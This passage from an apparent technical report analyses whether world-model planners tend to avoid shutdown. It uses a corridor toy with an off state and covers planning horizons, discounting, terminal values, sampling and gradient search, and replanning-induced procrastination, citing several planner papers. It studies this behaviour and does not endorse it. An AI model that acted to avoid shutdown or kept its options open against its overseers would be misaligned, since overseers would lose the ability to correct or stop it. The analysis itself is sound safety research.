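$$X=w_1c_1+w_2c_2+w_3c_3+w_4c_4+W m,$$

where m is again the reward of the best room. As in the discounted case, the probability of going right is the average value of X, so

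$$P(\text{right})=0.5(1-W)+0.9W=0.5+0.4W.$$

The probability therefore depends only on how much of the score comes from the rooms. A planner that adds up H rewards with equal weight puts (H − 4)/H of the weight on the rooms, if H is at least 4. This gives

$$P(\text{right})=0.5+0.4\,\frac{H-4}{H}.$$

For an infinite horizon with discount rate γ, W is γ⁴, which gives the earlier formula of 0.5 + 0.4γ⁴. A planner that both discounts and stops at H has

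$$W=\frac{\gamma^4-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H},$$

so with γ = 0.99 and H = 10 it goes right about 73.5% of the time.

The table compares the two ways of scoring a plan without discounting. The last column shows the limit that summed rewards would approach if the corridor led to more and more rooms.

| Horizon H | Final state only | Summed rewards | Summed rewards, unlimited rooms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
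| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The last column shows the most important difference from the theorems. Adding rooms pushes the probability towards 1 when only the final state matters, but even a million rooms can't raise it above 0.6 when the planner adds up five rewards, because the planner gets the best room's reward on only one of the five steps. A short horizon therefore limits the tendency however many options are added.

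The rewards in the corridor also matter. If all four cells have a reward of zero, the probability of going right is 0.9(H − 4)/H. This is 0.18 at H = 5 and exceeds one half only when H is greater than 9. A planner with a short horizon may choose shutdown just because the first steps of the alternative earn no reward.

These probabilities are averages over uniform rewards, and particular orbits can differ a lot. One orbit consists of the reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. For any horizon of at least 4, left is strictly better in four members of this orbit and right in one, as it was for the discounted agent, so an agent trying to avoid one bad state has reason to go left. Another orbit consists of the reward functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. For any horizon of at least 5, right is strictly better in 13 members of this orbit and left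 in one, with one tie. The corridor passes through several states that might hold the single reward, so an agent searching for one good state has even more reason to go right than the long-run count of nine rooms suggests.

All these figures describe a planner's choice at the fork, but they don't show what happens if it keeps changing its plan in later rounds.

### Scoring whole histories

A planner could also score the whole sequence of observations that a plan produces, without splitting the score into a reward for each step. Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a whole trajectory. Turner argues that this makes the power-seeking tendency far stronger, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon while the number of states does not.

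The original corridor is too simple to show this, because an agent that enters a room stays there. So suppose the agent can move from any room to any other at each step, or stay where it is. With a ten-step horizon, it chooses a room at each of steps 5 to 10, which gives 9⁶ = 531,441 histories on the right. The left still has only one history, ten steps in the off state.

If the planner scores only the final state, it goes right with probability 0.9, because from there it can finish in only nine rooms. If it adds up rewards, the probability is 0.74, because its best plan is to enter the best room and stay there. But if the objective gives each history an unrelated score, the theorem has 531,441 swaps available, so going left can be strictly better for at most one in every 531,442 members of an orbit.

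The tendency vanishes if the objective also distinguishes histories by the agent's actions. Suppose the agent chooses among nine buttons at every step after the fork. The buttons do nothing in the off state and the corridor, but in the rooms they determine where the agent goes next. Each side of the fork now has 9⁹ histories of actions and observations, about 387 million. One can swap all the histories on one side with those on the other, so each orbit splits evenly. The agent still loses all control over the world by going left, but this objective treats pressing different buttons as different outcomes even when the buttons do nothing.

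There seems to be little practical reason to build such an objective. Most of the planners described so far score the final predicted state or add up rewards, so the strong result for histories doesn't apply to them. The description "optimises an objective over the next ten steps" omits the information that determines whether the probability is 0.5, 0.74, 0.9 or almost 1.

### Discount rates as horizons

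Researchers often say a patient agent has a "long planning horizon", even if it has no fixed horizon. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, uses the phrase this way in his experiments on POWER. His agents plan over an infinite future, and he varies the discount rate.

Harris put an agent in small grids and mazes, where it could move in the four compass directions or stay put. He drew the reward of each cell independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, calculated the optimal policy for each draw, and averaged the results to get the POWER of every cell. In a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. The agent has more moves there and can reach any other cell in at most two steps, whereas it needs four to get from a corner to the opposite one.

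In Harris's maze experiment, which cells have the most POWER depends on how patient the agent is. Harris compared two junctions that each allow three moves or staying put. One is at least 10 steps from the bottom-right cell, and the other is at most 7 steps from every cell in the maze. With a discount rate of γ = 0.01, the two junctions have about the same POWER, since the agent considers little beyond its next move. Junctions then score highest, followed by corridors and dead ends, wherever they are in the maze. With γ = 0.99, POWER is concentrated around a few cells near the centre. Harris found the same pattern in an irregular grid of 220 cells when he raised γ from 0.1 to 0.99.

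This also explains why the POWER of the first corridor cell, which has only one exit, rises from about 0.5 at γ = 0.01 to 0.89 at γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent values places with many immediate options, while a far-sighted one values places from which it can eventually reach many things.

Harris also notes that the POWER of a cell always increases with γ. This holds in his grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. POWER falls as γ rises in Turner and colleagues' example of a state whose neighbour the agent can visit but not stay in.

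A common rule of thumb treats a discount rate of γ as a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For the corridor, the rule works well at long horizons, where ten summed rewards give 0.74 and γ = 0.9 gives 0.76, but badly at short ones. Four summed rewards give exactly 0.5, while γ = 0.75 gives 0.63, because a discounted agent always puts some weight on the rooms. Unlike Harris's agents, a planner with a hard cutoff can be completely indifferent to what lies one step beyond it.

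Harris's experiments measure POWER rather than choices, and his single-agent grids contain no off state. When a reader asked how POWER would change over a finite life, Harris suggested adding a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. That experiment, which he had not run, would be closer to the fixed-horizon case.

In a related experiment with two agents, Harris found that sufficiently far-sighted agents can value the option of trapping each other. One agent could trap the other by standing at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, although it preferred to preserve its own options. So longer horizons may affect how an agent values both control over others and its own freedom of movement.

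### Terminal values restore the long horizon

A short horizon does not limit a planner that has a good estimate of the return beyond it. TD-MPC2 and its descendants use a terminal value as this estimate. If the terminal value is perfect, a plan's score equals the best infinite-horizon return achievable by starting with its H actions, so the planner chooses the same first action as the optimal discounted agent for any H.

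Consider the draw of rewards from the start of this report, with 0.6 for the off state, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 for the cells, and 0.95 for the best room. A one-step planner without a terminal value compares 0.6 with 0.3 and goes left. With γ = 0.99, the exact terminal values are 60 for the off state and about 94 for the first cell. The same one-step planner now compares

$$0.6+0.99\times60=60\quad\text{with}\quad0.3+0.99\times94\approx93.3,$$

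and goes right. Over all draws it goes right with probability 0.5 + 0.4γ⁴, or 88%, just as an agent that planned the whole future would. A short search depth is therefore no evidence of short-sightedness.

In practice, the terminal value usually predicts the return from following a learned policy, which may not be optimal. Boyalakuntla and colleagues define their terminal value this way. Suppose the learned policy enters one of the nine rooms at random. An accurate estimate of its return is then the value of an average room rather than the best one, and a planner that searches up to four steps ahead goes right only half the time. If it searches five steps ahead, it can compare the rooms itself, and the probability of going right rises back to 0.5 + 0.4γ⁴. So deeper search can still matter when the terminal value is accurate, if the learned policy uses its options poorly.

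Boyalakuntla and colleagues provide some evidence that terminal values give real planners foresight. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid must keep its balance for a full 1,000-step episode. Their three-step planner succeeded in an average of 19% of test episodes across three training runs, and in 50.9% in the best run. When they went back to training the value estimate on one observed reward at a time instead of several, no run succeeded at all, even though the search was just as deep.

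The experiment shows that one can change how well a planner handles a long task without changing how far it searches. It doesn't show that the planner was reasoning 1,000 steps ahead. The humanoid earns reward at every step for staying upright, so much of the task is avoiding an immediate fall, and a learned policy also suggests actions to the planner. Three runs with such different results are also weak evidence.

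Their planner also reduces the terminal value when its several value estimates differ, which penalises unfamiliar states. At the fork, this could favour either side. The penalty would fall mainly on the off state if the training data contains many corridors and no shutdowns, and on the corridor if the robot has often been switched off but has rarely explored the rooms. The penalty is at most half the standard deviation of the estimates. In the draw above, the estimates for the first cell would therefore need a standard deviation of more than 67 to make the one-step planner go left, assuming that the estimates for the off state agree. That is large for a value of 94, but many draws are closer, and a smaller penalty would reverse the choice in those.

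LeWorldModel and similar planners have no terminal value, so their horizon is the search depth unless something outside the search supplies a subgoal that reflects the longer term.

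## Plans found by sampling or gradient descent

Checking every action sequence is impractical at long horizons, so real planners sample a few hundred sequences or improve a single sequence by gradient descent. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows for planners that miss the best plan, but it requires the choice to depend only on how good the available outcomes are. Most practical search methods violate that requirement.

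The corridor calculations below are original to this report. They use a horizon of five steps and score only the final state, so an exact planner chooses the off state one time in ten.

### Imperfect rules that the theorem covers

In Proposition A.11, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for several specific decision rules. Four of them describe agents that try to do well but don't always pick the best outcome:

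- **Best of k** draws k outcomes uniformly at random and picks the best one drawn.
- **Boltzmann choice** picks an outcome of utility u with probability proportional to exp(u/T). The temperature T sets how random the choice is.
- **Satisficing** picks at random among all outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold.
- **Quantilizing** picks at random from the top fraction of outcomes, such as the best tenth.

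These rules differ a lot in how reliably they find a good outcome. In the Pac-Man example, where the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a Boltzmann agent at temperature 1 chooses the ghost 99.3% of the time when the ghost is worth 10, and 0.7% of the time when it is worth 5. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses the ghost half the time in both cases.

But averaged over random rewards, all four rules choose the off state in the corridor with the same probability, 1/10. None of the rules depends on how the outcomes are labelled, and the ten rewards come from the same distribution, so each rule is equally likely to choose any of the ten states. (A satisficer chooses nothing if no outcome reaches its threshold.)

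Each rule has a rough counterpart among real search methods:

| Rule | Closest search method | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Best of k | Random shooting | Samples action sequences, not outcomes |
| Quantilizing | Cross-entropy method | Refits and resamples, and often executes an average |
| Boltzmann choice | MPPI | Averages sequences instead of picking one |
| Satisficing | Stopping at the first acceptable plan | Favours outcomes that many sequences lead to |

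### Many sequences, one off state

Random shooting is the simplest of these methods. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it as sampling action plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted score. It differs from best of k only in that the planner samples random sequences of actions rather than random outcomes.

The difference is large when shutdown is one of the outcomes. At the fork, half of all random sequences begin by going left, and all of those end in the off state. The other half spread evenly over the nine rooms, so each room gets 1/18 of the samples, compared with 1/2 for the off state.

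With one sample, the planner chooses the off state with probability 0.5. A second sample does not change this probability on average. Each sample is equally likely to be the better one, so the one the planner chooses has the same distribution as a single random sample.

With three samples, there are four cases:

- All three go left (probability 1/8), and the planner must choose the off state.
- Two go left and one reaches a room (3/8). The off state wins half the time.
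- One goes left and two reach rooms (3/8). The rooms are the same with probability 1/9, in which case the off state wins half the time. Otherwise it wins a third of the time. Together this gives 19/54.
- All three reach rooms (1/8), and the planner can't choose the off state.

The total is 1/8 + 3/16 + 19/144 = 4/9, or 0.444.

For the general formula, let j be the number of rooms with a higher reward than the off state. Every value of j from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The planner chooses the off state if none of its samples reaches one of those j rooms and at least one sample goes left, so

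$$P(\text{off})=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9}\left[\left(1-\frac{j}{18}\right)^k-\left(\frac12-\frac{j}{18}\right)^k\right].$$

The last column of the table shows how often the planner is more likely to choose the off state than a room, within any orbit where the ten final states have different rewards.

| Samples k | Chance of choosing the off state | Share of the orbit that favours it |
|---:|---:|---:|
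| 1 | 0.500 | None (all ties) |
| 2 | 0.500 | 5/10 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 4/10 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 3/10 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 2/10 |
| 30 | 0.121 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1/10 |

If the samples were uniform over outcomes, the theorem would guarantee that the last column never exceeds 1/10. Here that bound fails for k from 2 to 12 and holds again from k = 13 onwards. The average probability equals 0.1 only in the limit of infinitely many samples, but it is within 0.0004 of 0.1 at k = 100.

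So weak search reduces the tendency to avoid shutdown in this example but doesn't reverse it. The planner never chooses the off state more than half the time, and using the 300 samples in a single round of LeWorldModel's search would remove nearly all of the reduction.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result for quantilizers extends to non-uniform sampling distributions in which every outcome in the larger set is at least as likely to be sampled as every outcome in the smaller one. The corridor fails this condition because the off state is nine times as likely to be sampled as any single room.

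### What the planner samples

The figure of one half comes from having two actions at the fork, and would differ in other environments. Suppose 90% of random sequences end in shutdown, as they might for a robot that falls over unless it moves precisely. The planner then chooses the off state more than half the time unless it draws at least 17 samples. With 300 samples, the probability of choosing the off state falls to about 0.104.

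If only 1% of sequences lead to the off state, more search instead makes shutdown more common, because a planner that draws few samples usually finds none of those sequences. One random sample leads to shutdown 1% of the time, but the best of 300 does so about 9.5% of the time. In either case, with enough search the probability approaches the one in ten that comes from counting outcomes.

Designers can change these proportions without changing the objective. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that standard planners draw random actions that look nothing like the data the world model learned from. A random sequence makes a four-legged robot with eight joints twitch rather than step. They therefore trained a network to turn random numbers into realistic short action sequences, called skills, and had the same planners search over skills instead of raw actions.

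The comparison of the two approaches used three world models, including LeWorldModel. Across four standard tasks, success at reaching goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. For the four-legged robot, success at reaching a goal two maze cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%.

With LeWorldModel, sampling skills instead of raw actions raised the success rate of random shooting by 21 percentage points, while refining raw-action samples over many rounds raised it by only 3. Skills also made the model's predictions more accurate for the plans the planner considered, so a wider range of plans explains only part of the gain.

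The robot's distant cells resemble the winning lottery ticket from earlier, because the robot could physically reach them but a planner searching over raw actions almost never did. For such a planner, those cells barely count as alternatives to the off state. Learned skills also reflect the behavior in their training data, so a planner trained on recordings without shutdowns may rarely propose shutting down.

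### Refitting and averaging

LeWorldModel's planner searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which refits its sampling distribution to the best action sequences (the "elites") after each round. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) notes that CEM treats the world model as a black box, using only the sequences' scores. If CEM stopped after one round and executed a random elite, it would be a quantilizer over action sequences.

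Repeated refitting can help the planner find a rare good outcome, but it can also make it lose one. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) uses a planner that samples 384 action sequences, keeps the best 48 and runs four rounds. With these settings, suppose the off state in the corridor has the second-highest reward, and each round moves the sampling probabilities 70% of the way towards the frequencies among the best 48.

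Half of the initial samples reach the off state, and 1 in 18 reaches the best room. The elites are the best eighth of samples, so about 44% of them go right. After one refit, nearly 18% of new samples reach the best room. That is enough to fill the elite set, so the search settles on going right.

If the planner kept the best half instead, 89% of the first elites would go left, and after four rounds it would sample left about 95% of the time. It would then go left and shut itself down if it executed the most probable action, but it would go right if it executed the best sample, because about eight of the 384 samples in the last round would still reach the best room.

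Sampling-based planners differ in which action sequence they return. The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) executes the first action of the best sampled sequence. The CEM algorithm in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) returns the mean of the final distribution. Couso Coddou and colleagues also use a CEM algorithm that returns the mean.

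Model-predictive path integral control (MPPI) always averages. It gives a sequence a⁽ⁿ⁾ with cost Cₙ a weight that falls exponentially with the cost, and computes

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_n e^{-C_n/\lambda}\,a^{(n)}}{\sum_n e^{-C_n/\lambda}}.$$

λ acts as a temperature in these weights, which have the same form as Boltzmann probabilities. A Boltzmann agent picks one of the outcomes, but MPPI averages the sampled plans, so it can execute a plan that it never sampled. The planner in *WestWorld* (2026) executes the first action of this average and then replans.

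Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. Suppose an agent steers by choosing a number between −1 and 1. Values below −1/3 lead to the left corridor, values above 1/3 lead to the right corridor, and values in between lead to the off state. The rewards are 0.8 for the left corridor, 0.9 for the right corridor and 0.1 for the off state, cost is negative reward, and λ = 0.1. If the samples are spread evenly over the range, their weighted average is about 0.31, so the agent steers into the off state, even though the samples that led there carry only about 0.02% of the weight.

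A second round of samples centred on 0.31 moves the average to about 0.66, which leads safely to the right. But further rounds don't help a planner that executes the first average, and if the temperature λ is above about 0.72, that average falls in the off state for every set of rewards between 0 and 1. The planner then behaves like the rule that always picks the ghost, which isn't retargetable. CEM can fail in the same way when it returns the mean of elites from both corridors.

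### Gradient descent

If the world model is differentiable, the planner can calculate how the predicted cost changes with each action and adjust the actions to reduce it. The final plan depends on the initial plan and the shape of the cost surface. A gradient planner can make different choices in two environments whose outcomes have identical utilities, so Theorem A.13 does not apply to it.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) plots the cost of 50-step plans for pushing a T-shaped block, and the surface is jagged. A successful route often has to move away from the goal before approaching it, so a planner that accepts only immediate improvements gets stuck.

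Gradient descent can get stuck on plans that begin by turning the machine off. Changing the later actions in such a plan has no effect, and if small changes to the first action still turn the machine off, the cost surface is flat and its gradient is zero. In an idealised corridor where half of all starting plans lie in this flat region, a planner with a single random start shuts down half the time, whatever its objective. Swapping the rewards doesn't change its choice in those cases. A learned model might blur the boundary between shutting down and staying on enough to provide a gradient, but the planner would still depend on an accidental feature of the model.

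Starting from many plans at once helps a great deal. One planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) optimises 300 sequences in parallel for ten steps and executes the one with the lowest cost. This resembles best of k, except that an outcome's share of the samples is now the share of starting plans that descent leads to that outcome. If those shares matched the corridor's, 300 starts would again reduce the chance of shutdown to one in ten. The comparison with best of k is only approximate, because changing the rewards also changes the cost surface.

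Psenka and colleagues instead add random noise to the intermediate states during the search, so that the planner can escape poor plans. They report success rates up to 10 percentage points higher than existing planners at less than half the computing time. But *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEM did better than their planner when both used LeWorldModel and executed 50-step plans without replanning. On the block-pushing task, 27.7% of CEM's plans ended at the goal, compared with 0.3% for Psenka and colleagues' planner. On a two-room navigation task, the figures were 49.7% and 5%. So the outcomes a planner can reach depend on how well its search method suits its model.

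Random shooting, CEM and MPPI also fall outside Theorem A.13 when they sample action sequences, because their choices depend on how many sequences lead to each outcome or on how the actions average together. They can still satisfy the more general Theorem 3.6, which requires only that enough permutations of the objective switch the planner's choice from the off state to a room. Random shooting meets this requirement in the corridor once it draws 13 samples. Testing the requirement on a real robot would mean changing the objective and checking whether the planner can find the new outcome.

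## Replanning at every step

The theorems describe a single choice from one state and assume that the agent reaches the outcome it picks. A receding-horizon planner chooses again each time it replans, and the end of its planning horizon moves later each time, so it can end up in a state that none of its plans led to.

*AdaReP* (2026) compares controllers that solve the same planning problem but replan at every step, after a fixed number of actions, or when a measure of mismatch passes a threshold. The replanning schedule can matter as much as the objective, and replanning more often is not always better.

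### Time inconsistency

An agent is time-inconsistent if it abandons its earlier plan even though everything went as it expected. A robot that changes its plan after slipping is not time-inconsistent, because it is responding to new information. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) call time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

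The usual cause is a deadline that moves. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes m_k for the last cycle whose reward counts when the agent plans in cycle k. An agent with a known lifetime m uses m_k = m throughout. An agent with a moving horizon of length h uses

$$m_k=k+h-1,$$

so each new cycle adds one more cycle at the far end. This is how a receding-horizon planner without a terminal value scores its plans.

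*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which replanning at every step leaves an agent with nothing. The agent can claim a reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and on towards 1. Waiting itself earns nothing. With a horizon of two steps, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It always plans to claim the reward one step later, so it never does. An agent with a constant discount rate γ (geometric discounting) eventually claims the reward. By our calculation, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes 3/4 at the third step.

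Lattimore and Hutter also prove exactly which ways of weighting future rewards avoid the problem. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent, planning at time k, puts on a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

The agent may scale all its weights up or down over time, but the ratio between the weights of any two future moments must stay the same. If that ratio changed, one could choose a smaller reward at the earlier moment and a larger one at the later moment so that the agent's preference between them reversed as time passed.

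A moving cutoff fails this test. With a six-step horizon, the agent gives the reward at time 7 a weight of 0 at time 1 and a weight of 1 at time 2, and no scaling turns 0 into 1. A fixed lifetime passes because its weights never change. When the weight depends only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting passes. The economist Robert Strotz proved a version of this in 1955.

The optimal discounted agents in Turner's theorems are therefore time-consistent. A planner with a perfect terminal value makes the same choices, so it is time-consistent too, but a planner with a hard cutoff generally is not.

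A small violation does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on how much an agent's later changes of mind cause it to lose, judged by its original standards. The bound depends on how much the weights shift from step to step. For discounted rewards with a cutoff, it differs greatly between planners, according to calculations original to this report. With γ = 0.9 and a cutoff at 100 steps, the loss is below 0.0005, out of a possible total of about 9. With γ = 0.99 and a cutoff at five steps, the bound exceeds the most the agent could earn in five steps, so it guarantees nothing.

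*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why a moving-horizon planner can't fully foresee and allow for its own procrastination while still planning over a short horizon. To predict tomorrow's decision, the planner has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's, so it might as well use the later horizon today. The same reasoning applies to each following day, which pushes the horizon into the distant future.

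A very long horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an example of Hutter's, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of paid holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer the lifetime, the longer the best initial stretch of work, and with an infinite lifetime the agent works forever and never takes its holiday.

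Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the problem is common in games. Chess programs have long searched to a fixed depth, and serious inconsistency seems rare, presumably because few games reward delay the way their example does.

### A simulated procrastinator

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) looked for the effect in AIXIjs, a browser-based platform for simulating idealised agents. Their agent had an exact model of its environment, so any odd behaviour had to come from the weights or the search.

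At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or start a route that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. It planned 10 steps ahead using 10,000 samples of tree search, and each run lasted 200 cycles. Always taking the route earned 33,000 in total, compared with 792 for taking the small reward whenever possible.

With geometric discounting, Lamont and colleagues found no time-inconsistent actions at any discount rate they tried. They then tried hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), for values of κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8 the agent's plan was 0111111000 at every step, where 0 means taking the small reward and 1 means following the route. (The final zeros appear because the search stopped too soon to find a second large reward.) The agent took the small reward of 4, returned to its starting state, and made the same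 plan again. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating", and all 200 of its actions counted as inconsistent.

The printed settings don't quite explain the result. In a calculation for this report using the stated formula, starting the route at once scores about 101 and waiting one step scores about 90, so an exact planner would set off immediately. The paper also reports that the agent becomes far-sighted above κ = 1.8, although a larger κ gives distant rewards less weight. The code or the search probably differed from the description. But the mechanism is sound. If the large reward were 200 instead of 1,000, starting at once would score 21.1 and waiting one step would score 21.7, so an exact planner would produce the reported plan for ever.

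The geometric runs showed no inconsistent actions, even though a 10-step search with geometric weights has a moving cutoff and so fails Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The condition concerns all environments, so a planner that violates it may still act consistently in the one it is in.

### Waiting at the fork

In the corridor example, the agent could not procrastinate because it had to go left or right. We now add a third action, which keeps the agent at the fork for one step. The fork has its own reward, which the agent collects each time it waits. All results in this part are original to this report.

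Suppose the planner scores only the final state, looks six steps ahead, and gives one of the rooms the highest score. If it goes right immediately, it enters that room at step 5 and is still there at step 6. If it waits one step and then goes right, it enters the room at step 6. Both plans get the same score, so a planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting will wait. At the next step, the six-step horizon also ends one step later, so the plans tie again and the planner waits again. It never leaves the fork, even though every plan it makes ends in the room.

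If the deadline stayed at step 6, the planner could wait only once. With five steps left, it would have to leave immediately to reach the room in time. A planner that broke each tie with a coin toss would also leave, after waiting one step on average.

The planner can do better with a shorter horizon. At H = 5, it can reach a room only by leaving immediately, so leaving now does not tie with waiting.

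Some delays don't depend on ties. Suppose the third corridor cell has the highest reward of all 15 states. The agent can't stop there, so a six-step planner's best plan is to wait three steps, then set off and reach the cell at step 6. When it replans one step later, its best plan again starts with three steps of waiting. The agent therefore waits forever, and at every step the planner scores waiting strictly higher than setting off.

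The table shows where the planner ends up if the 15 rewards are independent and uniform, as before. For comparison, the first row shows results for an agent that maximises average reward and commits to one policy.

| Agent | Stays at the fork | Ends in a room | Ends in the off state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average reward | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Final state, H = 5 or 6, ties favour acting | 33% | 60% | 7% |
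| Final state, H = 5, ties favour waiting | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Final state, H = 6, ties favour waiting | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The planner in the last row keeps its options open more reliably than any agent in the theorems. An average-reward maximiser settles in the best of the eleven places where it could stay. The fork is only one of these, so the maximiser usually leaves it and gives up the other ten options. The procrastinating planner stays at the fork, where all eleven options remain available, but never commits to any of them.

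It also avoids shutdown under every objective, but not for the reason the theorems give. If the off state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, an average-reward agent turns itself off, and this sensitivity to reward is what makes it retargetable. The six-step procrastinator also plans to turn itself off, but going left now ties with waiting and going left later, so it stays at the fork. Permuting its rewards doesn't change where it ends up.

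So seeing a robot keep its options open is fairly weak evidence that its objective makes them worth keeping. A better test is to change the objective so that it favours shutdown and see whether the robot shuts down.

Planners that add up rewards can also stay at the fork, for a simpler reason. Suppose the fork has a reward of 0.5, the corridor cells 0, the best room 0.9, and the off state something below 0.5. Over H steps, staying earns 0.5H. Going right at once earns nothing for four steps and 0.9 for each step after that, so it is better only if

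$$0.9\,(H-4)>0.5\,H,\quad\text{that is, if } H>9.$$

When H is below 9, the planner stays forever, and when H is above 9, it leaves at once. At exactly 9, the two options tie. Below 9, replanning never changes the plan to stay, because the horizon is too short to make the walk worthwhile, however many rooms there are.

A short horizon can also make a planner shut down, as the earlier example of a corridor without rewards showed. If the off state is worth 0.6 and the other rewards stay the same, a planner with H = 8 turns itself off on the first move, because going left earns 4.8, staying earns 4.0 and going right earns 3.6. With the rooms unchanged, whether the planner keeps all its options or gives them all up depends on whether the off state is worth slightly more than the fork.

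Replanning treats these two mistakes very differently. A planner that waits too long can still leave later, if someone extends its horizon or its search happens to turn up a different plan. A planner that has shut itself down gets no further decisions. This matters for a noisy search. If a planner that means to wait goes left by mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that it has shut down within 1,000 steps is about 63%. (The theorems' one-in-ten figure doesn't build up like this, because it counts objectives, and the planner keeps the same objective each time it replans.)

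### Horizon-reset procrastination in a latent planner

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem in a system built on LeWorldModel. They replaced the planner's random search with a trained network that proposes a plan of five action blocks, checks it against the frozen world model and revises it three times. Each plan takes 20 world-model predictions, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method.

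Their first version did well on PushT, the simulated block-pushing task, only when it executed all five action blocks before replanning. When it replanned after every action block, its success rate fell from 88% to 52%. They point out that control theory predicts the opposite, since frequent replanning should let a controller correct its mistakes.

| Planner on PushT | Replans after one block | Replans after five blocks |
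|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy method | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner, fixed deadline | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, arrival-and-hold | 94% | 88% |

The paper gives two scores for the final version of LePlanner when it replans after every block, 98% in the abstract and 94% in the results section. According to an appendix, the 98% comes from the best pair of results among eleven random draws of test tasks. The single-block scores across those draws ranged from 88% to 100%, with a mean of 94.5%, so the table uses 94%. Each score is based on 50 episodes, and Bansal and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about eight points, so the 94% and 88% in the last row are effectively equal.

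They suspected a bug and ruled out six explanations, including random variation and errors in the world model. Allowing more steps didn't help either, as the success rate was 50% with a budget of 50 steps, 48% with 100 and 50% with 200.

This happened because training had rewarded the network for being at the goal at the end of the fifth block, so it learned to arrive then, even when the goal was only one block away. Bansal and colleagues compare two plans for such a goal. One reaches it in the first block and stays there, and the other approaches slowly and arrives in the fifth. Both score 0.0140 when judged by their final distance from the goal. The planner executes the first block of a slow plan, replans with five new blocks, and slows down again, which Bansal and colleagues call horizon-reset procrastination.

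The real system doesn't stand still as the corridor planner does. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the distance D from the goal after successive replans,

$$D_{n+1}=cD_n+b,$$

and found c = 0.579 and b = 0.041. Each replan removes 42% of the remaining distance and adds back a fixed amount, so the distance settles at b/(1 − c), or about 0.097. Apparently this is too far away to count as success, which would explain why extra time made no difference. (They inferred this from the success rates and did not convert latent distance into pixels.)

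The remedy changes only the training objective. Each training goal is an image from later in the same recording, so the number of blocks it took to get there, q, is known. The new objective measures the distance after block q instead of after block five, and adds a smaller penalty for drifting away afterwards. Bansal and colleagues call this arrival-and-hold. The network never receives q as an input and must infer from the images how soon it can arrive. For the two plans above, the new objective gives the slow one a loss of 0.1056 and the faster one 0.0221. The settling distance falls to about 0.039.

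In their ablations, the arrival term accounted for the whole improvement in success, and changing the weight on the hold term had no detectable effect. Removing the original objective's penalty along the path, so that only the final distance counted, cut success to 18%. Scoring only the final state also traps the planner at the fork. An arrival deadline at step 5 would free it there too, since a planner that waited would still be in the corridor at that step.

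The cross-entropy planner shows the largest effect, with success rising from 34% to 90%. LeWorldModel's planner also scores only the end of the plan, so it may procrastinate too, but Bansal and colleagues diagnosed this only in their own network and did not rerun the cross-entropy method with a different cost. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) reports that the cross-entropy method, like gradient descent, can get stuck when the pusher first has to move away from the goal. This could contribute to the failures, but it can't fully explain them, because the same search succeeds 90% of the time when its plans are carried out in full. Perhaps searching afresh after every block tends to make the planner abandon a detour halfway.

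*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) supports the view that the cost function often causes failures that seem to come from a limited horizon. With the published cost function, a latent planner's success rate fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. With one based on time, it was 98% at both distances. But with a different trained model, a learned cost function of this kind reached only 34%, while a cruder one based on position reached 70%, because the model's predictions had drifted away from the data the learned cost function was trained on.

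LeWorldModel usually executes all five blocks, which would hide procrastination. V-JEPA 2 is more exposed to it because it executes one action at a time towards a goal image. None of these experiments gave the planner an off switch, so they show how replanning can stop a machine from reaching its goal, but not how often it would stop one from shutting down.

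## Errors and omissions in the learned world model

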